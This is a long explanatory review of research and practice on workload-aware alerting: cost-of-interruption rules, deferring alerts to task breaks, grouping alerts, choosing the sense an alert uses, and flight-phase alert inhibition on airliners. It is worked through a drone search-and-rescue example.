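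Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, suggest that the software could change its alert rules when a workload score shows that the operator is overloaded. The score is part of a model they call WAFOS, for workload, anxiety, fatigue and other stressors. It needs no questionnaire or body sensor. With the weights in their example, it is

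score = 4 × drones in the air + recent alerts + response delays

A low-criticality alert adds 1 point, a medium one 2 and a high one 3, and each alert's points shrink by 30 percent every time step. Each step the operator takes to answer an alert adds another point. Suppose four drones are flying, a medium alert has just appeared, and a high-criticality request from five steps ago took the operator three steps to answer. The drones add 16 points, the new alert 2, the old request 0.5 and the delay 3, for a total of 21.5.

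The researchers give 60 as an example of a threshold above which the drones could make more decisions themselves and replace requests for the operator's input with notices that need no answer. With four drones, even a high-criticality alert at every step would raise the score only to about 26, so reaching 60 would take another 34 steps of response delay. With sixteen drones, the score would pass 60 without any alerts, even if all the drones were flying straight. That seems inconsistent with the delivery-drone study, which detected no such effect. The researchers call the choice of threshold an open problem and had not yet validated the model in human studies.

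A score that counts alerts can also make the display unstable. If hiding alerts removes them from the count, the score falls, the cap rises, and the hidden alerts all return. Two thresholds would help. For example, the system could lower the cap when the score passes 60 and restore it only when it falls below 45.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, argued for matching an alert threshold to the operator's workload. They modelled an automatic monitor and the person who checks its alerts as a single detection system. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed mathematically that this threshold is not the best one for the monitor and person together, and that accounting for the person's workload could produce large gains.

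Suppose 100 faults occur. With a loose threshold, the monitor catches 95 of them and raises 900 false alerts. With a strict threshold, it catches 80 and raises 100 false alerts. An operator with time to check every alert finds 95 faults with the loose threshold and 80 with the strict one. An operator who can check only 200 alerts, chosen at random, finds about 19 faults with the loose threshold and still finds 80 with the strict one.

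### Weighing delay against interruption

Caps and thresholds limit the flow of alerts but don't measure the value of each one. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) derived a rule that compares the expected harm to a person's current work from delivering an alert now (the cost of interruption) with the expected harm from the person learning its content later (the cost of delay). They developed the rule for notices about incoming email, but it applies to any alert.

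The cost of interruption depends on what the person is doing, which the system knows only as a set of probabilities. The rule therefore takes an average:

expected cost of interruption = sum of (cost in each state × probability of that state)

How much an alert disrupts the operator in each state also depends on the alert's form. A box that covers the middle of the screen until the operator closes it is more disruptive than one that appears and disappears on its own.

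For the cost of delay, Horvitz and colleagues start from what the person could do with the information. They compare the expected result of the best action now with that of the best action later, and the difference is what the delay costs. Since this is hard to work out for every message, they simplify by sorting messages into classes, each of which loses a constant amount per minute:

expected loss per minute = sum of (loss per minute in each class × probability of that class)

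Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that drone 3's battery is draining normally and a 10 percent chance that a cell is failing. Each minute of delay causes a loss of 0.5 units if the battery is draining normally and 5.5 units if a cell is failing. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5, or 1 unit a minute.

The remaining quantity is how long the delay would last. People look at things without being told to, and Horvitz and colleagues call the time between these unprompted checks the inspection interval. If the operator checks the batteries every ten minutes and last did so four minutes before the notice arose, she would find the information herself in six minutes. An alert sent immediately saves six minutes of delay:

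value of alerting now = expected loss per minute × minutes until she would find out anyway

The system sends the alert if this value exceeds the expected cost of interruption. When the inspection time is uncertain, the rule averages over the possible times.

Under the formula, an alert can become less worth sending while the system holds it. If two minutes pass and the operator is still due to check the batteries on schedule, an alert would save only four minutes of delay, because it can't recover the two minutes already lost.

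To estimate the loss per minute for email, the researchers trained software on about 1,500 messages sorted into high and low priority. Its clues included the sender, the number of recipients and phrases such as "right away". One of the researchers then rated the urgency of 200 messages, and the ratings correlated with the software's estimates at 0.9. The correlation is strong, but the ratings came from one person who had helped design the system, and they test only the estimated loss from delay, not whether the complete rule makes good decisions.

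### A worked example

Suppose that interrupting the operator does 10 units of harm at high load, because she may run out of time to judge the sighting, and 2 units at low load. Any unit works as long as harm from delay is measured in the same one. Each minute of delay to the battery notice does 1 unit of harm, and she would find the information herself in six minutes, so the notice is worth 6 units.

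If there is an 80 percent chance that her load is high, the expected cost of interruption is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4. This is more than 6, so the system holds the notice. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.8, so the system sends it.

| Loss per minute | Value of alerting now | 10% chance of high load (cost 2.8) | 80% chance of high load (cost 8.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
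| 0.25 | 1.5 | Hold | Hold |
| 1 | 6 | Send | Hold |
| 10 | 60 | Send | Send |

With these numbers, load affects the decision only for alerts worth between 2 and 10. The system should hold back an alert worth less than 2 even when the operator is idle, and send one worth more than 10 whatever she is doing. Between those limits, it should send an alert worth V only if the chance of high load is below (V − 2) / 8, which is 50 percent for the battery notice.

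The load estimate therefore doesn't always need to be precise. In the earlier example, a body sensor that was right 60 percent of the time moved the probability of high load to either 0.70 or 0.84. The expected cost of interruption is 7.6 at the lower probability and 8.7 at the higher one, so the system would hold the battery notice either way and doesn't need the sensor for this decision.

Errors in the harm estimates can matter more. If an interruption at high load does 7 units of harm rather than the estimated 10, the expected harm from sending the notice at an 80 percent chance of high load is exactly 6 units, so holding it is no better than sending it.

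Assuming a constant loss per minute is also wrong for some alerts. Horvitz and colleagues give the example of an email about a meeting. Delay leaves less time to prepare as the meeting approaches, but further delay usually does less harm once the meeting is over. Drone 3's battery also has a deadline. At 30 percent, a delay does very little harm for ten minutes, but after that the drone may be lost. Suppose losing the drone counts as a loss of 200 units and there is a 10 percent chance that the operator won't check the battery in time. Leaving her to find out herself then has an expected loss of 20 units, even if she would find out in six minutes on average. The system could still hold the notice during the sighting, but would need to send it well before the ten minutes ran out.

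### Learning what an interruption costs

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible measured the cost of interruption in dollars. They report that people were comfortable stating how much they would pay to avoid a particular interruption in a particular situation. An early version of their system inferred the user's situation from a hand-built network of probabilities, then averaged the dollar amounts to get an expected cost. In one example, a small alert with a chime had a higher expected cost than a large silent one.

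They then tried to learn the costs of interruption from recordings. A camera filmed each person's screen and part of the office from over the shoulder, while software logged mouse and keyboard activity, the programs in use, calendar entries, nearby conversation and whether the person was facing the screen. Each person then watched the video and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost, and could also give a dollar amount for each level and type of interruption. The software divided the recordings into two-second pieces and learned to predict the cost level from the logged events.

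The researchers report detailed results for two people, each recorded for about five hours.

| Model | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the person's most common level | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Camera, microphone and calendar only | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Computer activity only | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| All sources | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All sources, trained on the other person | 0.32 | 0.28 |

The figures are the share of pieces the software labelled correctly. Using computer activity alone was more accurate than using the camera, microphone and calendar together, which is encouraging for control rooms where people would object to being filmed.

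Overlap between training and test data may inflate the accuracy on familiar people, as in some of the body-sensor studies. This is because the researchers chose the two-second test pieces at random, while the first person's marked level changed only about once every 93 seconds on average.

The results on unfamiliar people are very poor. A model trained on one of two people did worse on the other than always guessing that person's most common load level. Training on data from three people raised accuracy to 0.55 for the first person and 0.66 for the second, but both were among the three, so this doesn't show how the model would do on somebody new.

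A dollar amount is also a doubtful measure for the river search because it reflects how much an interruption bothers the operator, while a missed sighting mainly harms the person in the water. Researchers could measure the effect of interruptions on the search more directly by sending notices at random moments in a simulated search and recording how much longer operators take to judge a sighting, how often they judge it wrongly and how often they run out of time.

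### Adding what the operator already knows

The email rule has no term for awareness. It hardly needs one, because a new email usually contains something the recipient hasn't read. An operator may already have seen drone 3's charge on its panel. The following extension is not part of the published rule, and nobody has tested it:

value of alerting now = (1 − k) × expected loss per minute × minutes until she would find out anyway

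Here k is the probability that she already knows. If k is 0.7, the value of the battery notice falls from 6 to 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. This is less than the cost of interrupting her even at low load, so the system holds the notice whatever her load is. If the system were certain her load was low, it would send the notice only if k were below about 0.67.

The extension assumes that holding back the notice does no harm if she already knows what it contains. That is reasonable if she knows the drone's charge and what it means for the search. If she has read "30 percent" without realising that the drone can't reach the east bank, k should be the probability that she knows about the east bank.

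The two estimates also depend on each other. An operator absorbed in drone 2's video is less likely to have seen drone 3's panel, so a system that estimates k and the chance of high load separately could make the wrong decision. Suppose k is 0.7 if her load is low and 0.2 if it is high. The notice is then worth 1.8 at low load and 4.8 at high load. With these figures, the system should still hold the notice in both cases, but the busy operator comes much closer to needing it than an average k would imply.

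Critical alerts should bypass this calculation. The alert that loses 10 units a minute is worth 60, but its value would fall to 6 if the system estimated a 90 percent chance that the operator already knew about the problem. The system would then hold the alert if the chance of high load were 80 percent. The awareness estimate may be based on a glance in which the operator took nothing in, which is a weak reason to withhold a warning about serious harm.

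### When load raises the priority

In the worked example, the operator finds the information in six minutes whatever her load, but a busy operator will probably take longer. Horvitz and colleagues allow for this by making the inspection interval depend on what the user is attending to. A longer interval can make holding an alert unjustified.

Suppose that at high load she would take 12 minutes to notice the battery. The value of the alert doubles to 12 units, which exceeds the 10 units of harm from interrupting her, so the system should send it. High load makes the interruption more harmful, but it also makes her less likely to notice the problem herself.

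The next table shows the net value of the notice (its value minus the expected cost of interruption) under three assumptions about how long she takes to notice at high load. At low load she takes six minutes in all three cases.

| Chance of high load | 6 minutes at high load | 12 minutes at high load | 16 minutes at high load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
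| 80% | −2.4 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | −4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

With 12 minutes, load still lowers the notice's priority, from 4 to 2, but no longer by enough to hold it back. At 14 minutes, load leaves the priority unchanged because it adds as much harm from delay as from interruption. With 16 minutes, load raises the priority. Load lowers an alert's priority only when it increases the harm from interruption more than the harm from delay.

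The alert's loss per minute therefore also determines whether higher load lowers or raises its priority. If high load adds six minutes to the time the operator takes to notice, the loss from delay rises by 3 units for an alert that loses 0.5 a minute and by 12 for one that loses 2 a minute. The loss from interruption rises by 8 in both cases, so higher load lowers the priority of the first alert and raises the priority of the second. A system that subtracted the same amount from every alert's priority when the operator was busy would wrongly lower the priority of the second.

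In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010), 74 people supervised simulated unmanned vehicles of several types. The larger the share of time an operator was busy, the longer vehicles waited for attention. Including this relationship in a computer simulation of the task made its predictions more accurate. The time vehicles waited is related to, but not the same as, how long an operator would take to notice a falling battery without an alert.

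Basic queueing theory suggests that the delay could grow very quickly. In the simplest model, tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length, and the average wait before the operator starts a new one is

average task length × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time she is busy. If tasks take one minute on average, the wait is 1 minute when she is busy half the time, 4 minutes at 80 percent and 9 minutes at 90 percent. Real operators reorder and abandon tasks, so these figures are only a guide. But if noticing times follow a similar curve, the case for sending an alert could become stronger just as she approaches overload.

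Two other considerations weaken that case. First, the rule assumes an alert informs the operator as soon as it appears, but an overloaded operator may miss it. If the interruption does 10 units of harm and the alert is worth 12 units when she takes it in, it is worth sending only if she has at least an 83 percent chance of taking it in. A system that didn't account for this could respond to overload by adding alerts that interrupt her without informing her.

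The system can also wait for her load to fall instead of leaving her to find out unaided. The penalty for waiting is 1 unit a minute plus 2 units for interrupting her at low load. This total is less than the 10-unit penalty for interrupting her now if the wait is under eight minutes, so waiting is clearly better during a 40-second sighting but not during a rescue that will keep her busy for half an hour.

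This rule requires a forecast of how long the load will last. Horvitz and Apacible trained their software to predict when the next period of low interruption cost would start, choosing among five time ranges from under a minute to over 15 minutes. For one person, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for always guessing the most common range. For the other, the gain was smaller, at 69 percent compared with 65. In a river search, the open tasks might give a better forecast, because the system has each request's expiry time.

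### Load and exposure to attack

A security alert may be most important when the operator is busiest. In the submarine proposal, Conklin and colleagues point out that travelling at shallow depth through crowded water increases the fire control technician's load and also makes a cyberattack more damaging and harder to recover from. A system that held back more alerts of every kind as load rose would show the technician fewer security alerts when they are most needed.

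High cognitive load raises the threshold for showing the operator an alert, but only for low-value alerts. Exposure to attack, which depends on the boat's outside connections, is estimated separately from load. High exposure lowers the threshold whatever the load.

The cost rule gives a reason for the separation. Load mainly affects the harm done by interrupting, while exposure affects the expected harm from delay by making it more likely that an alert is about a real attack. Suppose an attack would do 50 units of harm a minute, and the technician would discover it unaided in six minutes. If 1 percent of alerts are real when the boat has no outside connection, the expected harm from holding one back is 0.01 × 50 × 6, or 3 units. If 10 percent are real when a connection is open, it is 30 units.

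| State of the boat | Value of the alert | Cost of interruption | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and quiet, no connection | 3 | 2 | Send |
| Routine communications session | 30 | 2 | Send |
| Evading a torpedo, no connection | 3 | 10 | Hold |
| Crowded water, connection open | 30 | 10 | Send |

Merging load and exposure into one "busy" score would hide the difference between the last two rows. The technician has the same cognitive load in both, but only one justifies holding the alert.

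In the proposal, load also affects how much of an alert the technician has to review. Each alert comes with a step-by-step explanation written by AI software. The system can deal with the alert itself and log it, ask the technician to check only the riskiest step, ask for a review of the whole explanation, or, when the boat can communicate, send the case to specialists ashore. When the technician has little capacity, the system shows the technician only the riskiest cases, each as a single highlighted step.

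The proposal is least definite when load and exposure are both high. Two rules then change a low-value alert's priority in opposite directions, and Conklin and colleagues don't specify by how much. They say the result should depend on the alert's importance and on whether the boat can reach the specialists ashore. The cost rule measures both effects in the same unit, so the larger one determines the result, but someone would have to estimate the 1 percent, the 10 percent and the cost of an attack.

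A low exposure estimate can also give false reassurance. It reflects only current activity on the boat's connections, but malicious software that arrived during yesterday's communications session could become active while the boat is deep and evading a torpedo. The load rule would then raise the threshold for low-value alerts and could hold back early signs of the intrusion, which may look like such alerts. A safer estimate would stay high for some time after a connection closes.

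## When and in what form should a held alert be delivered?

While the operator judges the sighting, the system can hold drone 3's battery notice until she has confirmed or rejected the sighting, or until a fixed time has passed. It can also combine the notice with others, deliver it by sound or vibration instead of on the screen, or shorten it to a few words. Another option is to send drone 3 home without asking her and log the action.

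The cost rule for a single alert leaves out most of these options, because it compares only sending the alert now with leaving her to find out for herself. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of software that offers help unprompted, treat the timing, content and channel of a message as a single choice that includes staying silent. During the sighting, a small icon at the edge of the map may be worth showing even if a spoken sentence isn't, but a system that settled the timing first would hold back both. Waiting also has some value, because a few seconds later the system may have better evidence of whether she is busy.

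### Waiting for a break between tasks

People are usually easier to interrupt just after they finish a task. Miyata and Norman suggested in 1986 that finishing a task releases the mental resources it needed, so load dips briefly before the next task begins. Bailey and Iqbal, in *Understanding Changes in Mental Workload*, measured people's pupil size during computer tasks and found such dips between subtasks, with larger dips after larger pieces of work.

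Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, tested whether it helps to hold an interruption until a break between tasks. Fifty people did 18 tasks of about half a minute each, such as adding four-digit numbers or counting how often a word appeared in a table. Twelve times, a news summary or a stock-market question covered the screen and needed an answer. It appeared about halfway through a task for half the people and between tasks for the other half, so both groups had the same work to do.

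The people interrupted mid-task made 0.22 errors per task, compared with 0.11 in the other group. They rated the interruptions about 64 percent more annoying. On a scale from 20 to 80, their anxiety rose by 11.7 points during the session, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

The paper also reports that, among the people who were interrupted mid-task, interrupted tasks took 3 to 27 percent longer than uninterrupted ones. But Bailey and Konstan detected no difference between the two groups in the time spent on the tasks.

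People in the mid-task group made about as many errors on uninterrupted tasks as on interrupted ones. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people expected an interruption and reserved some of their attention for it. If that is right, an operator benefits from alerts held for breaks between tasks only when she trusts the system to wait, and a system that sometimes interrupts mid-task could lose much of the benefit. The experiment didn't test this.

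Bailey and Konstan knew in advance where each task ended, but a live system has to detect the breaks itself. Maleck and Gross's *From Lab to Field* lists several ways to detect them, including models of the task, signs that the person is available, and live estimates of load. Iqbal and Bailey's *Oasis* describes software that detects breaks in office work from a user's actions, without information about the task. It detects three sizes of break. For a programmer, switching from editing code to compiling it is a small break, moving to another file is a medium one, and leaving the program for a media player is a large one. When a program has something to report, it requests a break of a given size, and Oasis signals when the next one occurs.

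In *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, Iqbal and Bailey (2007) tested models that detect breaks automatically. In their earlier experiments, interruptions were less disruptive at larger breaks, but a person had marked the breaks and triggered the notifications by hand. The models found breaks reasonably well but were worse than expected at telling their sizes apart. Delivering notifications at breaks still reduced frustration and reaction time compared with delivering them immediately. The best size of break depended on what the notification was about.

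Breaks should be easier to find in the river search than in free-form office work, because the operator finishes reviewing a sighting by pressing "confirm" or "reject". But with four drones, tasks overlap. Drone 1 may need a new route just as she rejects drone 2's sighting, so the software should check for other open tasks before treating the button press as a break.

### Finding a quiet moment from the eyes

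A system can also look for low load directly. In *Interrupted by Your Pupil*, Katidioti, Borst and colleagues (2016) built a system that tracks the user's pupil size and interrupts when it indicates low load, without needing a description of the task. *TeamMeetingArranger* (Maleck and Gross) reports that, in a test of this system, people answering emails performed better when it chose the moments to interrupt than when interruptions came at random.

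*A Real-Time Interruption Management System Based on Eye-Tracking Data* applies the same idea to simulated air traffic control. Software trained on pupil data distinguished high load from low with 76 percent accuracy, and the system postponed each interruption until the next moment it classified as low load.

Even with that accuracy, a system waiting for a quiet moment could interrupt often, because it checks repeatedly. Suppose it checks every eight seconds during a 40-second sighting and has a 24 percent chance of wrongly classing each moment as quiet. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting through all five checks without interrupting the operator would be 0.76 to the power of 5, or 25 percent, so the system would interrupt about three sightings in four. Real errors tend to cluster, which would lower that proportion. The designer could also require two quiet readings in a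 row. With independent errors, the system would then interrupt about one sighting in five, but it would be slower to recognise a real break.

Pupil readings are already somewhat slow. In *Predicting the optimal time for interruption using pupillary data*, which also used an air traffic control task, the best predictions came from the median and trend of pupil size over the previous 12 seconds. A three-second dip in load could end before a system using those measures detected it. Where the software can detect the operator pressing "reject", the button press is probably a better signal than pupil size.

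### Putting a limit on the wait

Waiting for a break is risky if the break may not come. Under bounded deferral, the system delivers the alert when the user becomes free or when a preset time limit runs out, whichever happens first. The limit can differ between kinds of alert, so a battery notice might wait up to four minutes and a software update notice up to an hour.

In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani examined how long such waits would be for 113 people at Microsoft. Each person had defined what counted as busy, using rules based on computer activity and conversation near the desk. Over three working days, the average busy spell lasted 43 seconds, and most ended within a minute or two.

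The researchers treat the length of a spell as an upper bound on the wait, since an alert usually arrives when part of the spell has already passed. This overlooks the fact that more alerts arrive during long spells than short ones. The spells had a standard deviation of 52 seconds, so an alert arriving at a random busy moment would wait on average

(43² + 52²) / (2 × 43) = 53 seconds,

which is longer than the average spell. For most non-critical alerts that is still a short wait.

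The researchers also compared a week of two people's incoming email with records of when each was busy. If every message had set off an alert at once, 20 alerts would have reached the first person during busy spells and 80 would have reached the second. With a four-minute limit, those numbers would have fallen to 4 and 0. These figures were calculated from logs, and neither person worked with delayed alerts that week, so they don't show whether either person would have worked better.

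Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, choose the limit by weighing the harm of delay against the harm of interruption. In the earlier worked example, waiting another minute adds a penalty of 1 unit. It saves 8 units if the operator becomes free, because the penalty for interrupting her is 10 when she is busy and 2 when she is free. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if she has more than about a one-in-eight chance of becoming free in that minute.

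If that chance stayed the same however long she had been busy, the calculation would never produce a limit, and the system should either deliver at once or keep waiting. A limit makes sense when an operator who has been busy for a long time is likely to stay busy. Most sightings end within 40 seconds, so an operator who is still busy after three minutes is probably dealing with a rescue, which could last half an hour. Her chance of becoming free in the next minute is then only a few percent, so the system should stop waiting.

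A deadline also limits how long an alert can be held. If drone 3 turns back in ten minutes and the operator needs two minutes to choose a replacement for the east bank before then, the notice has to reach her within eight minutes, however busy she is.

Operators may behave differently once they know the system holds alerts. When Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off their email notifications, some opened their email more often than before and others less. An operator who starts checking the batteries every minute is interrupted by her own checks instead of by alerts. A limit she knows and trusts might prevent this, though the email study didn't test one.

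### Grouping alerts

Several held notices can go out together. In their work on email alerts, Horvitz and colleagues extend the cost rule to groups:

net value of a group = sum of the values of its messages − cost of one alert carrying n messages

An alert with more messages takes more of the operator's attention, but one alert with three messages usually disrupts the operator less than three separate alerts.

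Suppose drones 1, 3 and 4 each have a battery notice worth 6 units while the operator is busy with a sighting. Sending any one alone would do 10 units of harm, so the system holds all three. If each extra message adds 1 unit of harm, a single alert with all three is worth 18 units and does 12 units of harm, so sending it is better than leaving her to find out herself. Waiting is better still if the sighting will end in 40 seconds. The delay reduces the notices' combined value by 2 units, but the harm from the grouped alert falls from 12 units to 4.

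Adding up the values can overstate a group's usefulness. Horvitz and colleagues point out that messages arriving close together may concern the same thing. If cold weather is draining every battery, the operator learns most of what she needs from the first notice, and the other two are worth much less than 6 units each. The system could then write one new message, "all batteries draining fast", instead of listing three.

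Grouping also delays the earliest alert until the others arrive, so the system has to deliver the group by the earliest deadline of any alert in it. The alert with the least time left should come first, in case the operator reads only the first line.

### Choosing sight, sound or touch

Multiple resource theory predicts that an operator who is studying a video can take in a sound more easily than another picture. In *HeadRoom*, Dissanayake, Sasikumar and Nanayakkara (2026) built a system for wearable devices that chooses between sound and visual cues moment by moment. It takes in video and sound from the wearer's surroundings and predicts what comes next in each. If the video is unusually hard to predict, the system plays a sound, on the assumption that the wearer's eyes are occupied, and if the sound is hard to predict, it shows a visual cue instead.

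In the test, people wore a headset and watched three first-person videos of everyday activities, each about six minutes long. They pressed a trigger whenever they noticed a brief white square or tone. The signals went to whichever sense the system rated as freer during one video, to the busier sense during another, and to either sense at random during the third. The analysis covers 22 people.

In the most demanding video, which had fast movement and people talking, responses were 114 milliseconds faster when signals went to the freer sense than when they went to the busier one. But random choice was only 22 milliseconds slower than the system's choice, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Across all three videos, the gap between the freer and the busier sense was 8 milliseconds, also within chance. HeadRoom therefore gives some evidence that sending signals to the busier sense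 slows responses when a lot is going on, but none yet that its estimates work better than random choice.

Even the 114 milliseconds is uncertain. Each person saw the demanding video under only one of the three conditions, so the comparison is between groups of about seven people. The difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, although an analysis of the individual responses did support it.

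HeadRoom also measures the scene rather than the operator. Slow water seen from a hovering drone is easy to predict, so the system could rate the operator's eyes as free while she searches that water for a swimmer.

People noticed almost every tone but only about 86 percent of the squares, even though they responded to the squares 62 milliseconds faster. The difference in detection may matter more for alerts, because a one-in-seven chance of missing a battery notice is far worse than a delay of a fraction of a second.

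Bailey and Konstan cite an experiment by Latorella in which pilots made more errors after interruptions that came by sound, or that switched from one sense to another, than after other kinds. This is likely because people can leave an icon until they are ready, but they must listen to speech at once or miss it. This suggests using sound when the operator must notice an alert soon, and a silent icon when the alert can wait.

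Touch is a third possibility, and Dissanayake and colleagues propose adding it for moments when eyes and ears are both busy. A vibration can carry very little information, though. It could signal that drone 3 needs attention, but the operator would have to look at the screen to find out why.

### Messages that take time to say

A spoken notice takes seconds to deliver, and the situation can change before it ends. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) trained software to choose when to speak, what to speak about and for how long. They allow about 0.3 seconds per word. In their model, the listener starts to react about 0.6 seconds after the word that makes the required action clear, even if the sentence has not finished.

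Word order matters as much as length. "Recall drone three, it can't finish the east bank" takes 2.7 seconds to say, but the operator knows what to do after the first three words and can start acting after 1.5 seconds. "The east bank search can't be finished, so recall drone three" puts the action last, so she can't start for 3.9 seconds.

Hsu and colleagues tested the software on simulated people landing a spacecraft among hidden danger zones or driving past merging cars. They compared versions that allowed for different delays.

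| Delays the software allows for | Success in piloting | Success in driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Time to say the message | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Time to say the message and time to react | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Most of the gain comes from allowing for speech. In a harder version of the landing task, the full software began with short warnings, switched to longer messages once the craft was stable, and stopped when it was safe to descend.

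The good results depend on listeners reacting quickly. In the piloting task, versions trained mostly on delays of around 0.6 seconds never succeeded when the simulated pilots took about 0.9 seconds to react. Even a version trained for the longer delay succeeded only 11 percent of the time. An overloaded operator could easily take that long to react.

The software could also cut a message short or replace it when the situation changed, which had a drawback that the success rate doesn't capture. In driving, the simulated person understood and acted on only 18 percent of the full version's messages. Unheeded messages don't annoy a simulated driver, but a real operator who hears one abandoned sentence after another may stop listening. A language model simulated the listeners' understanding by estimating the word at which a person would grasp each message. Hsu and colleagues leave tests with real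 people to future work.

### Planning for several alerts at once

The operator has limited time to divide among alerts, so the best way to deliver one can depend on what else is waiting. ALARMS, the cockpit system whose workload score appeared earlier, plans for all current hazards together. For each hazard, it chooses one of three stages of automation, which provide increasing levels of help and each have their own display. The plan also depends on the time left before a deadline, after which dealing with the hazards has no value.

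Carlin and colleagues assume that high load halves the quality of the pilot's response and doubles its duration when the pilot gets the least help. They assume that both change by 25 percent at the middle stage and by only 5 percent with the most help.

An example with invented figures shows how load can change a plan. Suppose a pilot under low load needs four minutes to deal with a hazard with the least help from the automation, and the result is worth 10 units. With the most help, it takes one minute, but the result is worth only 6 units because the automation judges the hazard less well. If there are two hazards and six minutes left, the pilot has time to deal with one using the least help and the other using the most. Under high load, the least-help option takes eight minutes and is worth 5 units, while the most-help option takes 63 seconds and is worth 5.7. The automation should then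 do most of the work on both hazards, however much time is left, because that is both faster and worth more.

Carlin and colleagues demonstrate the planner with two warnings, a more serious one that another aircraft is too close and a less serious one about the landing gear. When the pilot's load is low, the plan gives the least help with both problems while more than eight units of time remain. It then moves the landing-gear problem to the middle stage of automation, and to the highest stage in the last 1.5 units. When the pilot's load is higher, the plan moves to higher stages earlier. The demonstration was a simulation with effects set by hand, so it doesn't show that pilots do better with such a plan.

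At the far end of this scale, the system handles the matter alone and logs it. Drone 3 could fly home at 15 percent charge without alerting the operator. Tang and colleagues argue that a system must have actual permission for such actions and shouldn't infer it from the user's behaviour, so her approval of the last ten recalls would not be enough. She could give permission before the mission starts. The system should still tell her at the next break that the east bank is unsearched, because she wouldn't learn this from a log entry alone.

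A planner requires figures on how alerts and load affect the operator, which a designer may not have. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) proposes learning a policy from results instead. Its setting is an industrial plant where an attacker triggers large numbers of false alerts to keep a security analyst from examining the real one.

Each time the analyst opens an alert, the system sets how many of the next alerts to make less noticeable, for instance by removing the sound or using a pale colour. The number depends on the opened alert's category, which covers features such as its source, complexity and possible damage. The analyst can still switch to the less noticeable alerts, and any left over go into a queue for later.

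The policy protects the analyst's efficiency, which in the model falls when too many new alerts arrive during an inspection. Suppose an inspection needs six minutes of full attention and has to finish within eight, the maximum delay for that kind of alert. If new alerts cut efficiency to 40 percent after the first four minutes, the analyst does only 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.6 minutes of useful work in the eight minutes, and the inspection fails. If fading the new alerts keeps efficiency at 90 percent for all eight minutes, the analyst does 7.2 minutes of useful work and finishes. But fading also makes the analyst less likely to notice alerts that arrive during the inspection.

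The system learns by trial and error how many alerts to fade, counting a finished inspection as a gain and an unfinished or ignored alert as a loss. In simulations, the learned policy reduced the risk from the attack by up to 20 percent compared with fading nothing. Huang and Zhu built the simulated analyst to lose efficiency under a flood of alerts, so the result depends on real analysts doing the same.

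Learning by trial and error is also harder to justify with a real analyst, since some of the trials would fade alerts that mattered. Because the system chooses how many of the next alerts to fade before it has seen them, it could fade the one that reveals the real attack. A safer version would leave every critical alert at full strength and count only the others toward that number.

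## How do working systems hold back alerts today?

Most of the systems described so far are prototypes, simulations or proposals. The methods in everyday use are simpler and rely on something easier to observe than what an operator knows or how busy they are, such as the phase of a flight, the state of a plant or the number of alerts an analyst can open in a day. In the river search, an equivalent rule would hold every non-critical battery notice while a sighting is open, regardless of who is on duty or how well she is coping.

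### Airliners

On an Airbus A320, a central computer collects faults and decides which to show the pilots. According to the aircraft's manual, as quoted in a reply in the pilots' forum thread *A320 cabin crew call to cockpit*, the computer inhibits some warnings and cautions in phases of flight such as take-off and landing, to avoid alerting pilots unnecessarily when their workload is high. The display then shows "T.O. INHIBIT" or "LDG INHIBIT".

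The computer divides a flight into ten phases, using events such as setting take-off power, reaching 80 knots and lifting off. Each alert has its own list of phases in which it stays silent. In the A320 tables reposted in AviationHunt's *21 Air Conditioning*, the alert for a cabin-pressure controller fault is silent in phases 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. These phases run from take-off power to 1,500 feet, and from 800 feet on the approach until the aircraft has slowed to 80 knots on the runway. Another alert, for a pressure valve that should be fully open on the ground, is silent from take-off power until the aircraft has slowed to 80 knots after landing. It is held back because it has no meaning in the air, and not because of workload, since the silent period includes the whole cruise.

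Flight phase is a rough substitute for cognitive load. Phase 6 lasts from 1,500 feet after take-off to 800 feet before landing, so a crew dealing with a storm and a sick passenger gets the same alerts as a crew with little to do.

Systems hold back alerts during take-off partly to limit pilots' load, but also because an alert may lead pilots to reject the take-off. This means stopping on the runway, which is dangerous at high speed. *Takeoff Safety*, a training guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration, estimates that crews rejected 143,000 of 430 million airliner take-offs up to the end of 2003. More than three-quarters of rejections began at 80 knots or less, and these almost never led to an accident. About 2 percent of rejections (some 2,900) began above 120 knots.

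Ninety-seven rejected take-offs ended in a serious runway overrun. If nearly all of these were rejected above 120 knots, about one in thirty rejections above that speed led to a serious overrun. In 55 percent of the overruns, the crew began to stop after V1, the speed beyond which there may not be enough runway left to stop. One captain rejected the take-off four knots above V1 because the co-pilot's side window had opened, and the aircraft hit a blast fence and caught fire. In about half of the 97 cases, the aircraft could have continued the take-off.

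An alert at 130 knots can therefore do harm even if the pilots have attention to spare, because they may act on it. The cost rule for alerts described earlier has no term for this harm, so a designer who used it for take-off would have to add the expected harm from a wrong response to the cost of interruption.

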